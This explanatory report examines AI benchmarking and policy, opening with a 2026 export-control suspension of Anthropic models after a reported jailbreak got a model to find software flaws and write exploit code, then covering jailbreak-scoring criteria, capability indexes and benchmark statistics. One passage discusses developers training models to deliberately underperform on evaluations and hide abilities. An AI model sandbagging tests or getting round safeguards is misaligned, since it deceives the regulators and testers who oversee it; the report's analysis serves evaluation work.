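The most important test evidence used in export control so far was a reported way around a model's safeguards, not a benchmark score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about it, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

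On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreigners from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

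Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This was evidence that someone could get past the safeguards, but it didn't show how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with an older model.

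Anthropic tried to answer that question by testing other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The demonstration was in effect a saturated test item, so it couldn't show whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the other models. A harder task using the same method might have revealed a difference.

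Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special hacking abilities. The company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others with the Amazon report to repeat. Rasser wrote in July that the technical details were still unclear, and that it was also unclear whether any third party had validated the findings.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Tests therefore influenced both the suspension and its end, but the government never published a standard that the model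 had failed or later met.

### How a clearer standard might work

Rasser argues that the United States needs a new agency with a standard process for judging such evidence. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and some people saw the order as retaliation. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on whether they were right, because even a sound security finding should go through a process that outsiders can trust.

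The standard for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic and other companies began drafting after the suspension has four proposed criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily people can find out about it

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things without it. The proposal would help companies and governments describe jailbreaks consistently, but a government would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before suspending a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

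### Thresholds based on scores

Governments can also write a threshold into export law in advance. The threshold in ECCN 4E091 depended on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate before it runs any tests. But computing is only a rough guide to ability, since better training methods can produce a stronger model with less computing.

China published a draft of new export restrictions on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. These two bans depend on a model's training data or use, so a developer couldn't escape them by getting a lower test score.

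The draft would also cover some models that companies deploy overseas. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it leaves out access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The US order in June had stopped foreigners from using this kind of access. A foreign customer using an API could therefore be outside China's proposed controls but within the American ones, even if the two models were equally capable.

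A threshold could instead use public rankings. If a government restricted exports of any model in the global top ten, the rule would adjust automatically as AI improved, since older models would drop out and become free to export. But a model that was still dangerous could lose its restrictions because ten others had overtaken it.

Saturated tests would make such a rule especially arbitrary. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the top ten models scored too close together to rank reliably. The difference between tenth and eleventh place could easily be luck, but it would determine which developer needed a licence.

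A ranking rule would also give developers a reason to score lower. They usually want high scores to attract customers, but a developer with valuable foreign business might prefer to rank just outside the top ten. It could decline to submit its best model, use a basic scaffold or limit the number of tokens. If the leading models' scores are as close as they were on GPQA Diamond, a change in settings could be enough to move a model out of the top ten.

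A developer could go further and train the model to do badly on the tests that count. This would be harder to detect than a low token limit, because an outside tester using the best available settings would still get a low score. If the model's weights were open, many people could try to bring out the hidden ability. But by the time anyone succeeded, foreigners could already have downloaded the model, and an export rule couldn't get it back.

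Governments could reduce these problems by running their own tests and basing controls on a fixed level of dangerous ability instead of a rank, which can change when a competitor releases a new model. Developers would still have a reason to hide what their models can do, so testers would need full access and enough time to look for hidden abilities.

### When export law restricts testing

Export law can also stop testers from sharing tests of dangerous capabilities. AI companies check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the experts they need are foreign. Under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan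 office.

Export controls can apply to a test's questions, the model's answers and the final report. A Canadian who writes prompts about making the poison ricin might receive information covered by the Commerce Department's rules. Test material about turning anthrax into a weapon could fall under the State Department's stricter rules. One round of testing could therefore require permission from both agencies, which can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests within weeks.

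Both sets of rules exempt some information that is already public. A benchmark made from published research is therefore easier to share than one made from confidential results, but it is more exposed to contamination. A model may also combine public facts into something new that the law controls, and this ability is one of the most important to test.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies don't need a licence to share some biological information with people from the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules have exemptions for some close allies, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Either department can also issue permits that last several years.

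It is unclear how often these rules have prevented a test. Bloomfield and colleagues rely mainly on legal analysis and do not document any test that a company cancelled. They do cite OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing and asked for a general permit. OpenAI would benefit from looser rules, but the delays it described are consistent with the licensing times.

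Bloomfield and colleagues recommend official guidance and a narrow exemption for genuine safety tests, with staff screening and regular audits. They would still keep export controls on AI, because the law can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer could be responsible for an illegal export. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to test what its model will reveal before releasing it.

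## How scores from many benchmarks are combined into one scale

In data from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. Since the model was the same, the 59-point gap reflects the difference in difficulty between the tests. Such differences make progress hard to follow when a harder test replaces a saturated one. Testers rarely run the new test on old models or the old test on new ones, and they would often learn little if they did. For example, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was clearly better.

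### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose testers ran an old model on an easy test, a new model on a hard test, and a model from the period in between on both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | 70% | – | 70% |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| New | – | 60% | 60% |

The old model has the highest average only because it never took the hard test. The middle model beat it by 20 points on the easy test, and the new model beat the middle one by 40 on the hard test. If the testers retired the easy test, the middle model's average would drop from 55% to 20% without any change in the model.

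### A curve for each test

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI, using each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Their formula is

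expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The two have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability more clearly, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range of capability.

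The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale of its public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only in relation to each other. A model that scores 140, for example, is halfway between those two.

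Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They didn't use release dates or computing power, so their method didn't assume the upward trend in the results. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

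### Linking two models through a third

The old and new models in the example never took the same test, but the middle model took both and can link them. If s is a score written as a fraction, the formula can be rearranged as

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/a.

If both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the middle model's capability is set at 130, that model's two scores give the difficulty of each test. Those difficulties then give the capabilities of the other two models.

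| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Difficulty of the easy test | 130 − 2.197/0.1 | 108.0 |
| Capability of the old model | 108.0 + 0.847/0.1 | 116.5 |
| Difficulty of the hard test | 130 + 1.386/0.1 | 143.9 |
| Capability of the new model | 143.9 + 0.405/0.1 | 147.9 |

The new model is about 31 points ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, 98% for the new model on the easy test and 6% for the old model on the hard one.

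All of this depends on the middle model's two scores. If a better scaffold had raised that model's score on the hard test from 20% to 30%, the test would seem easier, and the new model's estimated capability would fall by more than 5 points even though nobody had retested it. Using the better scaffold for every model would avoid this distortion, because the scaffold's help would count as part of the test's difficulty.

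Real data don't fully meet this condition. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but Ho and colleagues took most of the others from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models. Many linking models reduce the damage from any one unusual result, so the researchers leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

According to an outside summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch AI's index, using the same method and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

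### Why a saturated test loses its influence

The curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its steepness at a score s is a × s(1 − s), where a is the slope parameter. If a is 0.1, an extra point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 0.2 to a score of 98%.

Two models with capabilities of 145 and 155 would score about 53% and 75% on the hard test in the example. On the easy test they would score 97.6% and 99.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the paper's fitting method, a test's influence on a model's estimated capability depends on the square of the steepness, so a test on which the model scores 98% has less than 1% of the influence it would have at 50%. Epoch AI's current method assumes less noise in scores near 0% and 100%, which raises the figure to roughly 8%. Under both methods, a saturated test does little to separate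 the top models, but it still helps to place weaker ones.

A test that is too hard has the same problem. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

Saturated tests hid a real difference in hacking ability in 2026. Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Claude Mythos Preview, but Ho explains that many tests first used to compare them were close to saturated, and that some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. After newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out, a combined hacking index put the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

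The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which isn't true of a benchmark with impossible items. ExploitGym's builders estimated that only 60–70% of the software flaws it includes could be turned into the full attack the benchmark requires. Ho therefore treated 65% as the maximum, so a raw score of 52% counted as 80%.

### What the joined scale shows

Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its combined scale since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. No single benchmark could have shown this difference over the whole period.

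Ho and colleagues also searched their data for a change in the rate of progress and found that the rate nearly doubled in spring 2024. When they ran the same search on simulated data with no change, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result is therefore weak evidence by itself, though a separate study of the length of tasks that AI can complete found a similar acceleration that year.

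The long-run trend depends fairly little on which tests are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, the estimated yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their original scale in 95% of cases, close to the main estimate of 0.55. The ranking of models with similar scores is less certain. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlap.

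### An index with fixed weights

The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, running every test itself under the same conditions and taking a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, from November 2026. The tests are grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general, and each category counts for 25%.

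The company chooses the tests and sets the weights. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, counts for 15%, so a 10-point gain on it adds 1.5 points to the index. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, also counts for 15%. Its result is an Elo rating, which the company converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can see them and calculate a different average. In the ECI, a benchmark's influence comes from the statistical fit, which is harder to follow, but Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

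In a weighted average, a saturated test keeps its full weight. GPQA Diamond counted for 6% of version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, so a model that scored 94% on it received 5.6 index points. A model that scored 2 percentage points lower received only 0.12 fewer index points. The test therefore raised every leading model's total by almost the same amount and barely affected their order. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in September because it had saturated, and raised the share of the index based on private test material to 40%.

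Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly. When version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 (VentureBeat), even though the models hadn't got worse. The table below compares the version 4.0 scores reposted in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) with the version 4.1 scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published about two weeks later.

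| Model | Version 4.0, 31 May | Version 4.1, 16 June | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |

No simple conversion works for all three. Subtracting 5 from every old score would put Gemini at 52 instead of 46. The new version gave more weight to agentic tasks and used harder ones, which may explain Gemini's larger drop, but it is impossible to tell from the totals which change caused it.

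By October, none of the ten tests in version 4.0 remained in its original form. Old models don't automatically get new scores. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models that had a page on the company's site. Models with scores under both versions could link the two versions, as the middle model does in the example, but 15 models would give a much weaker link than 87.

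The ECI avoids these breaks by re-estimating every model and benchmark whenever new results arrive. Old values can shift slightly, but they all stay on the same scale. The weighted index is better for comparing models evaluated on the same current tests, while the ECI is better for tracking progress over several years.

### How well one number fits

The ECI's largest assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted scores with real ones. Overall, the predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The average was 71% across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% across those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as an S-shaped curve.

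The fit is good for such a simple model, but the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The predictions are accurate enough to tell apart models from different years, though they can easily be wrong about which of two current models will do better on a particular test.

Some of the errors had a clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best account for the differences between models. The first combination rises with scores on nearly every benchmark and captures about half of the variation. The second favours agentic tasks over vision and advanced mathematics, and its five highest-ranking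 models are all versions of Claude. This second combination was on the borderline of what random data would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

Other studies disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found only one.

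A single scale could fit the scores perfectly even if several separate abilities lay behind them. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, developers improve one underlying ability and models get better at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the contingent case a high ECI would be little help in predicting how a model does on a task that no developer has trained for.

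Training for particular benchmarks could also inflate the index. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers report with ones they don't, and found that models seemed slightly more capable on the reported ones. The difference equaled two to three months of progress and wasn't statistically significant. It is too small to explain the long-run trend, but it is an average, and the effect could be much larger for a few models.

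### Whether mathematics, hacking and law fit on the scale

Mathematics fits the single scale fairly well, since FrontierMath scores rise with general ability much as science and coding scores do. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a persistent gap for Claude models, but the gap had shrunk to within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The bigger problem for mathematics is a lack of tests that give scores in the useful middle range. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 3% on the Erdős problems, and the curve relating ability to score is nearly flat at both points. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, so neither result would count towards that minimum.

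The general index reveals very little about hacking because it contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes adding 34 of them to produce a separate Cyber ECI, which can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general ability. Epoch AI scales each subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can't show whether models have improved faster at hacking than at mathematics.

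Hacking may also involve more than one ability. Most of the tests in Ho's version of the index measured how well models exploit flaws, and in June 2026 he knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Avoiding detection seems to be a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra was no better at it than GPT-5.5, a weakness that a hacking index would not show unless it included tests of that skill.

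Legal knowledge could plausibly lie on the general scale, but none of the 38 benchmarks in the paper tests it specifically. Epoch AI warns that specialised models can have a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. This could apply to ATLAS, the model trained on tariff rulings.

Obedience to the law is much less likely to fit, because better models aren't necessarily more obedient. Epoch AI's current method requires every benchmark to have a positive slope, so a test on which better models did no better would get a slope close to zero and have almost no effect on any model's score. The ECI could therefore rise for years while models became no more law-abiding.

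The makers of a weighted index can choose to count good behaviour in the score. The Artificial Analysis index includes AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks in which a model gets no credit for a task if it does something the task forbids. But the test counts for only 5% of the total, so a model that broke the rules in every task would lose at most 5 index points, and it could make up for them by doing better on the coding tests.

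## Whether more benchmarks mean better measurement

Someone who wants more benchmarks can argue from three premises:

- New tests restore the headroom that saturated tests have lost.
- Different tests cover different abilities.
- With enough tests, the faults of each one average out.

Adding tests can improve measurement by increasing coverage and by averaging out errors in individual tests. But the more a new test differs from the existing ones, the more coverage it adds and the less it can correct their errors. For example, if a test of avoiding detection has a faulty grader, adding mathematics tests won't correct its scores.

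### Headroom alone is easy to find

A test can leave plenty of room for improvement and still be useless. Models once had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but progress on a benchmark built from such quirks would have revealed little about anything else. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that people have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

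Burnham proposes starting with a question that matters and then building a test to answer it. One of the nine questions on Epoch AI's list is whether trailing developers are equally far behind in every field. A developer with limited money might concentrate on coding and neglect less popular subjects. A test in a neglected subject could then reveal a gap that doesn't show up in coding tests, even if the test is easy for the leading models.

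Another question on the list is how well training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI hasn't named, although developers probably didn't train them on it. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. These tests are informative here because their tasks are unfamiliar, which matters more than how hard they are.

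Burnham is also less alarmed by saturation than many people. On Epoch AI's podcast, he says that this is almost a golden age of benchmarking, because earlier, weaker models could do so little that there wasn't much to measure. People may now be able to answer a smaller share of their questions about AI with benchmarks, but they can answer more in total. He suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski adds that AI helps people build benchmarks faster, and guesses that it doubles his speed.

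Burnham leads a team that builds benchmarks, so he has a stake in this view. Even if he is right, anyone who wants to choose between the leading models still needs tests that those models have not saturated.

### What twenty tests are worth

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so twenty benchmarks provide fewer than twenty independent pieces of information. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the idea that each benchmark measures a separate ability as a naive assumption of many leaderboards.

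Suppose there are k tests with equally spread scores, and any two of them have a correlation of r across models. If each score has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of m independent scores would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that the k tests are worth:

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to 20/16.2, or about 1.2, independent tests. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

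The formula counts everything the tests have in common as repetition. That makes sense for someone who wants a profile of many separate abilities, but not for someone who wants to measure the general ability that the tests share. A high correlation between tests makes that general ability easier to measure. If it accounts for 80% of the variation in each test, it accounts for about 99% of the variation in the average of twenty tests.

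The correlation also depends on which models the analyst includes. Almost any two tests will correlate across a mix of weak and strong models, because the strong models do better on both. Suppose frontier models vary only a third as much in general ability as the whole collection does. The shared part of the variance then shrinks to a ninth of its previous size, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.3, and the same twenty tests are equivalent to about three independent ones. Benchmarks that look redundant across several years of models may therefore still add information to a comparison of the latest ones.

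### How strongly benchmarks correlate

Recent studies find strong correlations between tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten tests, using results from Artificial Analysis. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard that combined six tests. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for these studies' results, assuming that every pair of tests is about equally correlated.

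| Source | Tests | Models | Variation explained by one factor | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 19 | 90% | 1.1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 156 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Sha and Zhao | 6 | 4,576 | 76% | 1.3 |

Sha and Zhao's own estimate for the six tests is 1.7. Their measure uses squared correlations, which gives less weight to moderate overlap between tests. By either measure, the leaderboard's six tests provided far less separate information than six independent tests would. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the overall ranking counted their shared signal twice.

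In Sha and Zhao's data too, the correlation between benchmarks depended on which models were included. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests.

Few of these results concern hacking or obedience to the law, and none of the 22 benchmarks in Sha and Zhao's wider survey tests either. Skill at exploiting software flaws seems to rise with general ability, but the results for GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3 suggest that avoiding detection and obeying the law don't rise with it. IFEval, which measures how well models follow instructions, is the closest thing to a compliance test on the six-test leaderboard. Its correlation with MuSR was only 0.32.

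Another benchmark could add most in these subjects. A test unrelated to the twenty in the example would provide as much information as one independent test, which is nearly as much as the twenty provide together. But it would have less than 5% of the weight in a plain average of all 21, so the average would reflect little of what it measured.

### Why rankings can outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks worked as well as they did. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data secret. Instead, they put it online and competed on the same questions for years, yet the benchmarks kept identifying better methods.

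Hardt's explanation, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that model rankings carry over from one test to another even when scores don't. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph. Koyejo reports in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers collected a new set of test photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The new photographs were harder for every model, so the drop largely cancelled out in comparisons between models.

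This argument is weaker for language models because developers train them on different data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its training included more tasks like those in the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same examples for each benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the training. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

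Before the extra training, the two mathematics tests agreed less with each other (0.55) than with tests of common sense (0.64). Afterwards, they agreed more with each other (0.84) than with the common-sense tests (0.72). Some of the apparent differences in the models' abilities therefore came from differences in their preparation. This weakens the coverage premise, because tests can disagree without measuring different abilities. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement using a method that needs no separate training examples.

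The largest of the 61 models had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. Outsiders also can't easily retrain most frontier models before each test. Equal practice shows which model has the most potential, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures models as released, and a customer who uses a model that way benefits from whatever preparation the developer gave it.

### When a weak model changes the winner

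Hardt warns that the stability of rankings doesn't extend to leaderboards that combine many tasks. The more the tasks differ, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall order. Suppose five tests rank three models, and a model gets one point for each rival it beats on each test.

| Model | Place on tests 1–3 | Place on tests 4–5 | Points without C | Points with C |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
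| A | First | Last | 3 | 6 |
| B | Second | First | 2 | 7 |
| C | Third | Second | – | 2 |

Adding C, the weakest model overall, moves B ahead of A, although A and B have not changed. If A had beaten B on all five tests, adding C could not have reversed their order.

A plain average of scores avoids this problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But the result depends on how much each test counts. When Sha and Zhao assigned random weights to the six tests on their leaderboard, the leading model changed 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

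### Faults that don't average out

Averaging more tests reduces error much faster when the tests' errors are independent. If each of 20 tests has a typical error of 4 points and the errors are unrelated, the average has an error of 0.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has an error of 2.3 points, and adding more similar tests could not bring it below 2.2.

Unequal preparation is one likely source of shared error. A developer that trains its model on exam questions can raise its scores on dozens of exam-like benchmarks at once. Another source is using the same AI judge for many tests, since, as Hardt points out, such judges are biased in their own favour.

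Tests with different formats, builders and graders are less likely to share faults. Covering many subjects can add little breadth. MMLU-Pro covers 14, from physics to history, but by Sha and Zhao's measure they provide only as much breadth as 1.1 independent subjects. They conclude that varying how tasks are structured adds more breadth than varying their topics.

### Wins by chance and selective reporting

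Every extra test also gives a developer another chance to win by luck. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent tests, and on each test has a 2.5% chance of a lead that looks significant. The chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the developer announces only that result, readers won't know about the other 19 tests.

The usual correction divides the 2.5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the lead required for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.0. Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

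*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. If developers chose independently, any two announcements would both include it only about 22% of the time. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly built.

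Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but there are innocent explanations too. An image model and a coding model need different tests, and a benchmark released late in 2025 had little time to appear twice. Baack and colleagues also left out the technical documents that accompany many models, which can contain further results.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer with five equally good versions of a model could report the best score on each test. On a 400-question test with a standard error of 1.5 points, this would raise the reported score by about 1.7 points on average if the versions' errors were independent.

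*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes companies comparing their models with rivals' outdated scores, and *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported. An advantage of a point or two can change which of two current models looks better, but it is small compared with the gains models have made on many tests within a year. Selective reporting therefore probably distorts comparisons between particular models much more than it distorts the long-run trend.

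It also affects which subjects the public hears about. None of the 231 benchmarks covered bias, harm or safety, including whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in a document. Developers usually put such results in technical documents. Tests of compliance could add more new information than another mathematics test, but developers are less likely to include them in an announcement.

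### Do high scores predict results in use?

Even a varied and fully reported collection of tests could measure little of what happens when people use the models. Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point towards the better model, and as a certificate, which has to show that a model is good enough to trust. The ImageNet results support using benchmarks as compasses, but the 11-point drop is a reason to be wary of using them as certificates.

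Koyejo cites interviews in which academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. A company can try a model on a small scale before committing to it, but a regulator often needs evidence before the model is in use and has to expect that developers will train for any test named in a rule.

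Few studies compare benchmark scores directly with real-world outcomes. Adamczewski says that if he had known in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than he saw when models scored about 50%. He also thinks that progress on GDPval, which OpenAI presented as something like an early indicator of automation, isn't fully reflected in productivity statistics.

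Burnham thinks people expect too much from such tests, because GDPval's tasks are self-contained and real jobs rarely are. He cites Florian Brand, who worked on the same GDPval report and compares such tasks to fixing a single bug. AI agents that can fix bugs have changed how software engineers work but haven't replaced the profession.

Productivity statistics also depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and many other factors, so they are a weak test of GDPval. Trials closer to real work are more informative. The best agent completes 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. These results suggest that high scores on self-contained tasks overstate how much of a job a model can do. But graders judged the work in both trials, and neither shows whether using the models made a business more productive.

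A better study would randomly assign different models to workers and check whether workers got better results with models that had higher benchmark scores. It would need many models, because with only five, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Adding older models would make a correlation easier to find, but that correlation could come entirely from the difference between old and new models, and a buyer usually wants to choose between current ones.

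Hacking scores may have been a useful warning. Burnham writes that hacking benchmarks were arguably already a cause for alarm before a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But one incident chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, because it leaves out any high scores that weren't followed by an incident.

### The case for fewer, better-maintained tests

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark weaknesses, including gaming, poor documentation and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Adding another test with the same weaknesses doesn't solve them. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, Koyejo and Truong want to work with benchmarking organisations to correct or remove flawed tests.

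Maintaining a benchmark takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers and covered little more than a quarter of the benchmark. Few organisations could do that for dozens of tests.

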